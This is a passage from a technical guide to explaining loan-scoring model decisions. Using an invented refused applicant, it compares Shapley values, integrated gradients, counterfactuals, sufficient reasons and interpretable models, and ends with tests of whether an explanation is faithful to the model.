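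Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined this idea with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls if the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows in every combination. But the theorem does not specify v, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe how researchers disagree about how to define it for a model. A vendor who advertises SHAP as the unique fair attribution has still made several choices that the theorem does not justify.

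A Shapley value is also easy to mistake for the effect of changing a feature. The refused applicant might subtract income's 0.20 from her score of 0.70, get 0.50, and conclude that the bank would refuse her even with an adequate income. With that income, she would score 0.40 and get the loan. Günther and colleagues explain that the subtraction works only for additive models, in which each feature has its own separate effect. They propose publishing, next to the SHAP values, how much the prediction changes when one varies the feature for similar people.

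### Getting Shapley values for a large model

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^M sets of features. With twenty features and 100 comparison applicants, that takes more than 100 million queries for one letter. The oldest shortcut is to average over a random sample of feature orders. The 2016 paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* found that a regression gave much more accurate estimates than this sampling for non-linear models such as decision trees.

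That regression became KernelSHAP. Like LIME, it switches features off, queries the model and fits a weighted linear model, so it also works without access to the model's internals. It differs in its weights, which Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values: (M − 1) / [C × k × (M − k)], where M is the number of features, k is the number switched on and C is the number of different sets of that size. With twenty features, a set of one has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a set of ten, so KernelSHAP can skip most of the middle-sized sets with little loss of accuracy. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that the result is exact if the user evaluates every set and an estimate otherwise. The user chooses how many sets to evaluate and which comparison data to use.

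Many scoring models consist of hundreds of decision trees, each a series of questions that ends in a number. Developers can explain these models with TreeSHAP, a later extension that *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) mentions. The model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. Each end point of a tree depends only on the few questions that lead to it, so the software can work through the end points instead of all sets of features, without random sampling. But TreeSHAP needs access to the trees, so a bank that can only send queries to its supplier's model has to use KernelSHAP instead. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP their top score for faithfulness, but they meant exact values and noted that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful.

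### Integrated gradients: following the slope

Neural networks allow a different approach because software can calculate their gradients, which show how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. But the gradient at the case being explained can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input's attribution is zero even though raising it from 0 increased the output.

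Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the comparison point x′ to the case x and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope of F in direction i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the loan formula, the slope for income is 0.10 + 0.20D. D rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the line, so its average is 0.50 and income gets 0.20. By the same calculation, debt gets 0.30 and the late payment 0.10. These are the Shapley values again, but the two methods can disagree, for example when the output is the smaller of two inputs. For the case (1, 3) and the comparison point (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

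In practice the software adds up slopes at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5 percent of the true integral, and up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and to use more points if they do not. With their formula, the loan applicant's attributions add up to 0.70 with two points and 0.61 with twenty, compared with a correct total of 0.60.

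The method needs access to gradients and an output that changes smoothly, so it cannot explain the loan decision itself. Along the line, the decision jumps from grant to refuse about 73 percent of the way, and the slope is zero everywhere else, so all three attributions would be zero. Decision trees have the same problem because their outputs change in steps. The line also passes through applicants who cannot exist, such as one with half a late payment.

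Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. The user still has to choose a comparison point in every case.

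### One refusal, several correct answers

The same method can give different attributions, depending on which output is explained and what the applicant is compared with. All the rows below show exact Shapley values for the same invented applicant. When the output is the decision, a refusal counts as 1 and a loan as 0.

| Explained quantity | Comparison point | Income | Debt | Late payment | Question answered |
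|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | No problems | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Why is her score 0.60 higher than that of an applicant without problems? |
| Decision | No problems | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Why did the bank refuse her and not an applicant without problems? |
| Score | High debt only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | Why is her score 0.40 higher than that of someone equally indebted? |
| Decision | High debt only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Why did the bank refuse her and not someone equally indebted? |
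| Score | All eight kinds of applicant, equally common | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.05 | Why is her score 0.35 above the average? |

The decision changes to a refusal once both income and debt have been added. Each is added second in half of the orders, so they share the attribution for the decision equally. The late payment gets none, because adding it never changes the decision. This makes the decision version more useful in a refusal letter. The score version is more useful to an auditor, who also wants to know about influences that didn't affect this decision.

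The zeros for debt are more dangerous. They are correct, because both people in the comparison have high debt, so debt cannot explain any difference between them. But if the bank printed "high debt: 0" without saying whom the applicant was compared with, she would think her debt was harmless, even though clearing it would have got her the loan.

The meaning of an attribution also depends on the scale of the model's output. Chen and colleagues measured a loan model's output in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. On that scale, an attribution of 0.30 does not mean 30 percentage points, and a recipient cannot know this unless the bank states the scale.

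### When the inputs are correlated

With a single comparison applicant, v(S) is computed by giving every feature outside S the comparison applicant's value. With a set of comparison data, there are two ways to fill in those features. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the data without regard to the features in S, so v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest) over the data. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from people who share the applicant's values for the features in S, so v(S) is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but income, for example, tends to be related to housing, savings and debts.

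*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the consequence with a model that has two yes-or-no inputs but uses only the first. Suppose the inputs are whether an applicant has a low income and whether they rent their home, and the two match in 90 percent of cases. Half of all applicants have a low income, and the model outputs 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. For an applicant with a low income who rents, the interventional values are 0.50 for income and 0 for renting, while the conditional values are 0.30 and 0.20. Renting gets conditional credit when it is added before income, because knowing that someone rents raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.90, even though the model doesn't use that input. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in a model of mortality with health data on 25,535 people. Body mass index received conditional credit because it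 correlated with other features, although they had left it out of the model.

The interventional version combines one person's feature values with another's, so it may run the model on a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how this forces a model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. The model's arbitrary outputs for such inputs are then included in the average. The conditional version avoids such unrealistic combinations but, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects, requires a second model of how the features relate to each other. An error in that second model can distort the explanation even if the original model is simple.

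Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data. They trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values. They then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their average one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in log odds, and the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates the difference between the versions well but provides little independent evidence for either. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for 40 genes that determined a simulated drug response among 1,000 candidates.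 The conditional ranking found more of them because it spread credit across related genes.

The interventional version is better for a letter to a refused applicant. It fits the Court of Justice's demand for the principles actually applied, since a conditional value can attribute the refusal to a fact that the model never received. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also recommends the interventional version for a loan applicant who asks which features directly help her. An auditor may still want the conditional version. It can reveal whether other features act as proxies for ethnicity after a bank has removed ethnicity from its model, although Chen and colleagues point out that simpler correlation checks can too.

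Knowing that a bank used SHAP is not enough to tell which version it used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which in practice gives the interventional version. Günther and colleagues note that the widely used software package shap also implements that version.

### Merging, splitting and recoding features

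Attributions depend on what is counted as one feature, which someone decides before any of these calculations. Suppose the invented bank replaces its high-debt column with two, one for card debt and one for other loans, and treats debt as high only when both are high. The model decides every case as before, but a refusal now needs three facts instead of two. With a comparison applicant who has none of them, each fact gets 1/3. Debt's total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and income's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. To get the old attributions back, the bank would have to switch both debt columns on and off together, as one feature, rather than add up their shares afterwards.

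Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured such effects with US census data. One task was to predict whether each of 46,144 people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. In one person's explanation, age was the most important feature, with a value of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then sorted ages into twelve equal-width bands and replaced each age with its band's median. The model stayed the same, but age fell to fifth place with a value of 0.37.

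In their main experiments on age, they trained a new model for each way of coding it. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings, and it often fell three to five places where it had been the most important feature. (The data have only eight features, but each category of a feature such as occupation gets its own column.) Part of this change is justified, because a model trained on broad age bands uses age differently and a faithful explanation should change too. The example with the unchanged model is more worrying for a bank, because the decision procedure stayed the same.

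Putting White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could also bring the importance of race close to zero. Once two groups share a category, attributions to that column can't show whether the model treats them differently. An auditor therefore needs the coding rules as well as the attributions, especially since a company could choose the coding to hide something.

### Choosing a method and fixing its settings

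For tabular data such as loan files, the bank should calculate exact Shapley values if it can, either by going through every combination of features when there are only a few, or with TreeSHAP. KernelSHAP is the next choice if the bank can only query the model. LIME has little advantage because it needs the same kind of queries and also requires a kernel width that nobody can justify from the loan file. If the model is additive, the bank can read the contributions from the model itself.

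Images have too many inputs for pixel-by-pixel Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, going through the pixels in just one order would take 10,000 calls to the model, while integrated gradients takes 20 to 300. They suggest a black image as the comparison point. Under the formula, a black pixel in the picture then always gets zero because it does not differ from the comparison point, even if the model recognises the object by its dark outline. LIME does not need access to gradients and can switch patches of the image to grey. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that patches cannot explain every model, for example one that labels a photograph "retro" because of its overall sepia tint.

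For text, a network first turns each word into a list of numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the comparison point, although it does not correspond to any real word. The developer can add up the attributions within each word's list to get one attribution per word. LIME deletes words instead. This works with any text model and is easier to explain to a reader, but the shortened sentences may be unlike anything in the training data.

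Whichever method it chooses, the bank should write down the following before it explains its first decision:

- the model version and the explained quantity, including its scale;
- the comparison point, or the exact file of comparison data;
- for Shapley values, whether they are interventional or conditional;
- the coding of the features, and which columns count as one;
- the software version, the number of samples or steps, and the random seed, which makes a random procedure repeatable;
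- for LIME, also the sampling rule, the distance measure, the width and K.

Fixing the settings in advance keeps letters to different applicants comparable and prevents staff from trying several versions until they find a convenient one. The bank still needs separate tests to check whether the resulting numbers are faithful to the model. It should also explain the comparison in the letter in ordinary words, such as "We compared you with an applicant who had an adequate income, low debt and no late payments."

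## Counterfactuals, sufficient reasons and interpretable models

A feature attribution divides a score among the inputs, but the refused applicant may have more direct questions. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have got her the loan, and a sufficient reason identifies which of her facts made the refusal certain. The bank could also avoid post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable model.

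### Finding the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define a counterfactual explanation in terms of the score: with other values for certain variables, and everything else the same, the model would have returned score p′ instead of p. Ideally the values change as little as possible. To find such a case, the software keeps the model f fixed and searches for a new input x′:

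min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's file, y′ is the score she wants, and d is the distance between the two files. The software solves for x′ repeatedly and raises λ each time, until the new score is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature k typically lies from its median in the data. Dividing each change by MADₖ gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes explanations shorter.

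They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. The counterfactuals described changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search gave one student a race of 0.3, although the only valid values were 0 and 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search proposed impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, it changed only the exam scores and, for Black students, race. This was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that predictions don't depend on race, because it covers only some of the facts on which a prediction depends.

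The invented bank would have to adapt this distance. For a yes-or-no fact, MAD is zero unless exactly half of the people in the data have it, so the formula would divide by zero. Simply counting the changes works better. The refused applicant has three possible single changes:

| Change to her file | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.30 | grant |
| Adequate income | 0.40 | grant |
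| No late payment | 0.60 | refuse |

The squared term can also favour a change that would not reverse the decision. If the bank sets the target at 0.49, just below the cut-off, the term is 0.0081 for the change in income, 0.0121 for the late payment and 0.0361 for the debt. Removing the late payment therefore ranks above removing the debt, even though the bank would still refuse her without the late payment. DiCE, a later method, makes every counterfactual cross the decision boundary by a margin. According to Sovrano and colleagues, it also searches for several counterfactuals at once and favours sets whose members differ from one another.

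### Advice that a person can act on

Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something within their control. Günther and colleagues cite Ustun and colleagues (2019) as proposing counterfactuals for recourse in lending. Useful advice has to involve few changes, realistic values and actions the person can take. The software can enforce this with constraints, for example that age may only rise, race stays fixed and at most two facts change. An auditor should run the search without the constraint on race, because a counterfactual that changes race may reveal discrimination.

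Counterfactuals for images need particular care to keep their values realistic. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out that searching for a counterfactual is mathematically almost the same as searching for an adversarial example, a barely visible change that makes a network mislabel a picture. The altered picture usually lies slightly outside the range of real images, so it is a poor guide to what would have to be different in the world.

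The loan applicant has two good counterfactuals, and they call for different plans. She could put her spare money into repayments to reduce her debt, or she might pay for a training course to raise her income. If she splits the money, she could end the year with slightly less debt and slightly better pay, but both might stay in the same categories and leave her score at 0.70. Each counterfactual needs one change, so we cannot use distance to decide which plan is better. The bank should give her both counterfactuals and tell her that either change is enough.

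Neither counterfactual describes what would happen if the applicant acted on it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell deliberately left out any causal model, so their method changes one feature and holds the others fixed. One of their reasons is that people also use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. If the high debt in the applicant's file belongs to another customer, correcting it changes nothing else in the file, and 0.30 is her correct score.

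Acting on a counterfactual can have side effects. Suppose the bank's cut-off were 0.25, and it refused a neighbour whose only problem was high debt and whose score was 0.30. According to the counterfactual, his score would be 0.10 without the debt. He sells the van that he needs for work and clears the debt, but then he loses income and misses a bill. His score returns to 0.30, and the bank refuses him again. A change can also improve an applicant's file without improving the finances it describes. If the applicant moves her debt into her partner's name, her score falls, but the household owes as much as before.

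Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old applicant whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that saving more than required cannot hurt her and that being two years older will not matter. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. One of their illustrations shows the decision boundary of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), where someone who works more hours than the counterfactual requires is refused again.

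They give an example of a letter that states the limits of its advice, based on a decision tree they trained on German credit data. The bank advises an applicant to save 100 DM, but adds that this works only if she does not open a checking account and that changing jobs may alter the result. The invented bank could give a stronger assurance, because it never refuses anyone with low debt. An applicant who clears her debt will be approved whatever happens to her income and bills, as long as the bank keeps the same model and cut-off.

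### What made the refusal certain

A set of facts S is sufficient if every possible applicant who shares those facts gets the same decision:

for every x′: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then decision(x′) = decision(x)

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation (AXp), is a set of facts that guarantees the AI's decision but would no longer do so if any fact were removed.

In the loan case, an applicant with low income and high debt can only score 0.60 or 0.70, and the bank refuses the loan at either score. With low income and a late payment, the score can still be 0.30, and with high debt and a late payment it can be 0.40, so neither pair guarantees a refusal. All three facts together are sufficient, but the late payment is superfluous. Low income with high debt is therefore the only sufficient reason.

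Counterfactuals lead to the same answer. As Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) describe in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, every sufficient reason contains at least one fact from each minimal set of facts whose change could reverse the decision. Changing the applicant's debt alone or income alone could reverse the decision, so the reason must contain both.

Other decisions have several sufficient reasons. If the cut-off were 0.35, low income with high debt would guarantee her refusal, and so would high debt with a late payment. A letter giving only the first pair would be true, but she might raise her income and be surprised to be refused again at 0.40. The reasons can also differ in length. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes a reason from which no fact can be removed from one with the fewest facts possible.

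### How solvers find sufficient reasons

A solver is a program that determines whether any input satisfies a set of logical conditions. The developer translates the model into such conditions, fixes some of the applicant's facts, and has the solver look for an input that has those facts but gets the opposite decision. If none exists, the fixed facts are sufficient for the decision.

The usual procedure, which *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes for neural networks, starts with all the facts and tries to remove them one at a time. In the loan case, the software first lets the late payment vary. The solver finds no applicant who gets the loan, so the late payment stays out of the reason. When the software also lets the debt vary, the solver finds an applicant who gets the loan, so the debt goes back in. The same happens with the income, so after three checks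 the reason is the debt and the income.

The number of checks grows linearly with the number of features, but each check can be hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports efficient methods for random forests and boosted trees, which are commonly used to score tabular data. Listing every reason is harder, and *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) notes that this is still computationally challenging for random forests.

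Neural networks remain more difficult. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. The leading earlier tool, VERIX+, took between 14 and 185 seconds on average to explain one image, depending on the network. FAME took 5 to 9 seconds, but the sets of pixels it found could still include unnecessary ones. Removing these with VERIX+ brought the total to between 9 and 138 seconds. The paper also explains decisions by a deeper network, a ResNet that classifies small photographs, for which exact methods are impractical, but it does not prove that those explanations are minimal.

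These guarantees are much narrower than the one in the loan case because they cover only small changes to the image, at most 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. An equivalent guarantee for the loan would cover only applicants whose income and debts were almost the same as hers. The explanations are also long, at 114 to 333 pixels on average, so a person could not read them as a list of reasons.

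Solvers need access to the model itself. A bank that can only query its supplier's model could train an imitation and analyse that, but Boumazouza and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original.

Anchors approximates sufficient reasons with short if-then rules, which takes less computation and requires only queries to the model. It randomly varies the case and estimates how often the decision stays the same when a rule holds. For the applicant, the rule "low income and high debt" is right every time. But suppose 96 percent of the variations with high debt also have a low income, and the bank accepts rules that are right 95 percent of the time. Anchors could then return "high debt" alone, and the applicant would not learn that income mattered.

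### The dispute over Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no sufficient reason. The late payment is irrelevant in this sense, but its Shapley value for the applicant's score is 0.10. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that such mismatches make Shapley values a misleading measure of importance.

The loan case alone is weak support for their view, because the late payment gets zero if the bank explains the decision instead of the score. But their objection also applies to decisions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features from four up, there are models and cases in which an irrelevant feature has a Shapley value at least as large as any other feature's.

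*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example, a model with two yes-or-no features, A and B. The model outputs 1 whenever A is 1. When A is 0, it outputs 1.5 if B is 1 and −0.5 if B is 0. In the case to be explained, both features are 1, so the output is 1. Feature A alone guarantees this output, whatever the value of B.

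With all four inputs equally common, the average output is 0.75. Fixing A first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. But if B is already fixed, the average is 1.25, and fixing A lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so A gets zero. B adds 0.50 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed after A, so it gets 0.25. A reader who took these values as a ranking would think only B mattered.

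The critics have since narrowed their criticism. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejected every explanation tool based on Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traced the problem to the average output that SHAP divides among the features, and proposed dividing other quantities instead. In the simplest version, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. Feature A then gets 1 and B gets 0. For the loan refusal, income and debt get 0.5 each and the late payment gets 0.

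Defenders can reply that the two methods answer different questions. Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* argues that importance depends on the quantity being explained and the comparison data, as well as on the model and the person, because each choice of quantity and data defines a separate question. On this view, 0.10 correctly measures how much the late payment contributed to the score, while a sufficient reason shows what guaranteed the refusal.

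That settles the loan example, but only partly settles the example with A and B. The zero for A correctly averages two opposite effects, but it is a poor explanation of what decided the case. A bank that lists its largest Shapley values under the heading "main reasons for our decision" invites readers to mistake such averages for what decided the case. It is harder to tell how often this mistake occurs with real credit models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges that it covers a restricted set of classifiers, and notes that exact Shapley values cannot feasibly be computed for many complex ones. Where a solver can handle the model, the bank should check that every fact in its letter belongs to at least one sufficient reason.

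### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, summarises Rudin's objections that post-hoc explanations are unstable, are often unfaithful to the model, and give no formal guarantee of accountability.

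Three kinds of model are common candidates:

- **Scorecards** are points systems like those that the FDIC describes.
- **Small decision trees** ask a few questions in order. The invented bank's tree would need only two: is the debt high, and if so, is the income low?
- **Additive models** add up a separate curve for each feature, so their SHAP values also show what changing a feature would do.

Even a decision tree can produce a misleading explanation. Suppose the bank's tree tests late payments before debt and income. The applicant's path then contains three facts, although two of them are enough to guarantee the refusal. The bank would still have to remove the unnecessary fact before explaining the refusal to her.

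Whether a simpler model is less accurate depends on the data and on what the bank does with the score. For example, the bank could drop the interaction from its formula and use the additive score 0.05 + 0.20I + 0.30D + 0.10L. Every score would differ from the original by 0.05, which could matter if the bank used the scores to set interest rates. But with the cut-off at 0.50, all eight kinds of applicant would get the same decision. With a cut-off of 0.35, the simpler formula would also refuse people whose only problem was high debt, and people with a low income and a late payment.

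This comparison shows only how closely one formula's results match the other's. To measure the loss of accuracy, a bank has to test both models on later customers whose data it did not use to build either, and compare the predictions with what those customers repaid. It should also count how many decisions differ, since a small difference in average accuracy may affect many people near the cut-off or none at all.

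Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defend complex models on practical grounds. They argue that a duty to convey a model's internal logic to lay people could rule out many standard methods, whereas a counterfactual helps the applicant without explaining that logic. They also cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair reduced accuracy and slightly increased racial bias. The experiment concerned the choice of features more than the form of the model, but it gives a reason not to trust a model just because it looks reasonable. The argument for counterfactuals is stronger for the applicant than for an auditor, who needs to know how the model treats everyone else.

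Leonelli accepts much of Rudin's criticism but argues that her remedy is no longer available in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes letting the language model extract facts from documents while the reasoning is done by a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. He illustrates the design with a benefits claim but does not test it, and he regards the translation from text to variables as unsolved. An error there could give a claimant a clear explanation based on the wrong facts.

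His objection hardly applies to a bank whose inputs are already columns in a table. Such a bank should build a good interpretable model first and keep a more complex one only if tests on its own customers show a gain that justifies the extra work of explaining it. It can then choose the form of explanation to suit the question it has to answer.

| Form | Question it answers | Answer for the refused applicant | What it leaves open |
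|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the score | How much did each fact add, compared with an applicant without problems? | Income 0.20, debt 0.30, late payment 0.10 | Which facts decided the case |
| Attribution of the decision | How much did each fact contribute to the refusal, on the same comparison? | Income 0.5, debt 0.5, late payment 0 | What she could change |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which change to the file would have reversed the decision? | Low debt or an adequate income | Whether she can make the change, and its side effects |
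| Recourse advice | What can she do to get the loan? | Clear the debt or raise her income | Whether the bank will keep the same rule |
| Sufficient reason | Which facts guaranteed the refusal? | Low income with high debt | How far her score was above the cut-off |
| Anchor | Which short rule nearly always gives this decision? | Low income with high debt | Rare exceptions to the rule |
| Interpretable model | How does the model treat every applicant? | The formula and the cut-off | Whether the rule is justified |

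## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Nobody has a separate record of a black box's true reasons, so evaluators have to test explanations indirectly, by changing the model or its inputs and checking whether the outputs change as the explanation implies. Sovrano and colleagues relied on expert judgement for their scores because they found no measures that suit every kind of explanation.

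Explanations also tend to be vague about what they claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation has to make an accurate claim about the model, but that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what the claim is. "Debt: 0.30" could mean that the applicant's score would fall by 0.30 without the debt, that debt mattered more than income, or that debt was a main reason for the refusal. The first reading is false, since her score would fall by 0.40, and the other two are true. Evaluators need to decide which reading they are testing before they choose a test.

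### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a paper on methods that highlight the important parts of an image:

1. Explain one of the trained model's predictions.
2. Replace the model's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer.
3. Explain the same input again with the same settings.
4. Compare the two explanations, for example by rank correlation.

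If the explanation hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. In another version, the evaluator trains a second model on data with shuffled outcomes and compares the explanations of the two models.

The bank could try this by rearranging the weights in its formula. Suppose low income now adds 0.20, high debt 0.10 and a late payment 0.10, and the extra 0.20 applies when low income and a late payment occur together. The refused applicant still scores 0.70, but her Shapley value for income rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the value for debt falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the value for the late payment rises from 0.10 to 0.20. A standard letter that always gives the late payment as the reason would stay the same and fail the check.

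The check is an easy way to reject a method, but passing it does not show that the method is right. Software that mixed up the income and debt columns would pass, because its wrong numbers would also change when the model changed.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests how an attribution ranks the features. The evaluator removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and records the score each time. Here, removing a feature means giving it the value of a comparison applicant with none of the three problems. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so the area under the curve is small. For M features, the normalised area is

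area = (1/M) × Σ (score before the step + score after the step) / 2

The applicant's Shapley values rank debt first, then income, then the late payment. Removing these features in that order lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.30, then 0.20, then 0.10, which gives an area of (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.30. The opposite order gives an area of 0.43.

Insertion starts with the comparison applicant and restores the refused applicant's facts in order of importance. The score should rise early, so a larger area is better.

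| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, income, late payment | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| debt, late payment, income | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| late payment, income, debt | 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Deletion cannot distinguish the first two rankings, although the second puts the late payment above income, because each of the other facts adds 0.10 once the debt has been removed. Insertion does distinguish them, which is a good reason to run both tests. An area also needs a baseline. The six possible rankings have an average deletion area of 0.36, so even the best result here is only modestly better than a random ranking.

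The choice of comparison point can reverse the result. If the comparison applicant has high debt but no other problem, "removing" the debt changes nothing. The ranking that starts with debt and ends with the late payment then scores 0.53, and its exact opposite scores 0.47, which is better. Shapley values calculated with the same comparison applicant would put income first and debt last, and score 0.40. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows with examples and theory that how attribution methods rank under both tests depends heavily on how the evaluator replaces the removed features. For example, one evaluator might add noise to part of an image, while another fills the gap with plausible content. Evaluators should therefore test an explanation with the comparison point used to produce it, and then with another reasonable one.

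### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many letters simply list reasons without numbers. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for such lists in 2020, for models that classify text:

sufficiency = score − score with only the named facts

comprehensiveness = score − score without the named facts

A good explanation has a low sufficiency value, because the named facts produce nearly the full score by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness value, because the score depends heavily on those facts. The table shows the results for letters that name two of the applicant's three facts, again using an applicant with no problems for comparison.

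| Facts named | Score with only these | Sufficiency | Score without these | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income, high debt | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| high debt, late payment | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| low income, late payment | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Only sufficiency distinguishes the true reason for the refusal from the pair in the second row. A letter naming all three facts would get the best possible scores on both measures (0 and 0.60), even though the late payment did not affect the decision. Evaluators should therefore compare only explanations of the same length.

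The two measures can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another invented model starts at 0.10, adds 0.40 for an unpaid tax bill or a court judgment (but no more for both), and adds 0.30 for a recent move. An applicant with all three scores 0.80. If the letter lists only the judgment, sufficiency is 0.30 and comprehensiveness is 0, because the tax bill alone still adds the 0.40. If it lists only the move, the values are 0.40 and 0.30. Lower sufficiency values and higher comprehensiveness values are better, so the judgment is the better explanation on the first measure and the move on the second.

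### Checking the size of the attributions

If a letter gives numbers, the evaluator can test them as predictions. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, is the average squared error over a chosen set of changes to the input:

infidelity = average of (change predicted by the attributions − actual change in score)²

Which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator tests. If the bank removes the applicant's three facts one at a time, her Shapley values predict falls of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, but the real falls are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, so infidelity is about 0.007. An attribution consisting of the real falls would get a perfect 0. But if the bank removes all three facts together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 0.60, while the other attribution predicts 0.80 and gets an infidelity of 0.04.

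Other measures use correlation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selects one, Faithfulness Estimate, which compares attributions with the changes in prediction when the evaluator alters the features. Scores range from −1 to 1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a bank could double every attribution in its letters without changing the score.

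### When removal creates unrealistic inputs

All the removal tests run the model on altered files, some of which may not resemble any real customer. Suppose everyone in the invented bank's training data with a low income and high debt also had a late payment. A complex model could match the formula for every kind of applicant in that data and still return an arbitrary number, say 0.05, for an applicant with a low income, high debt and no late payment.

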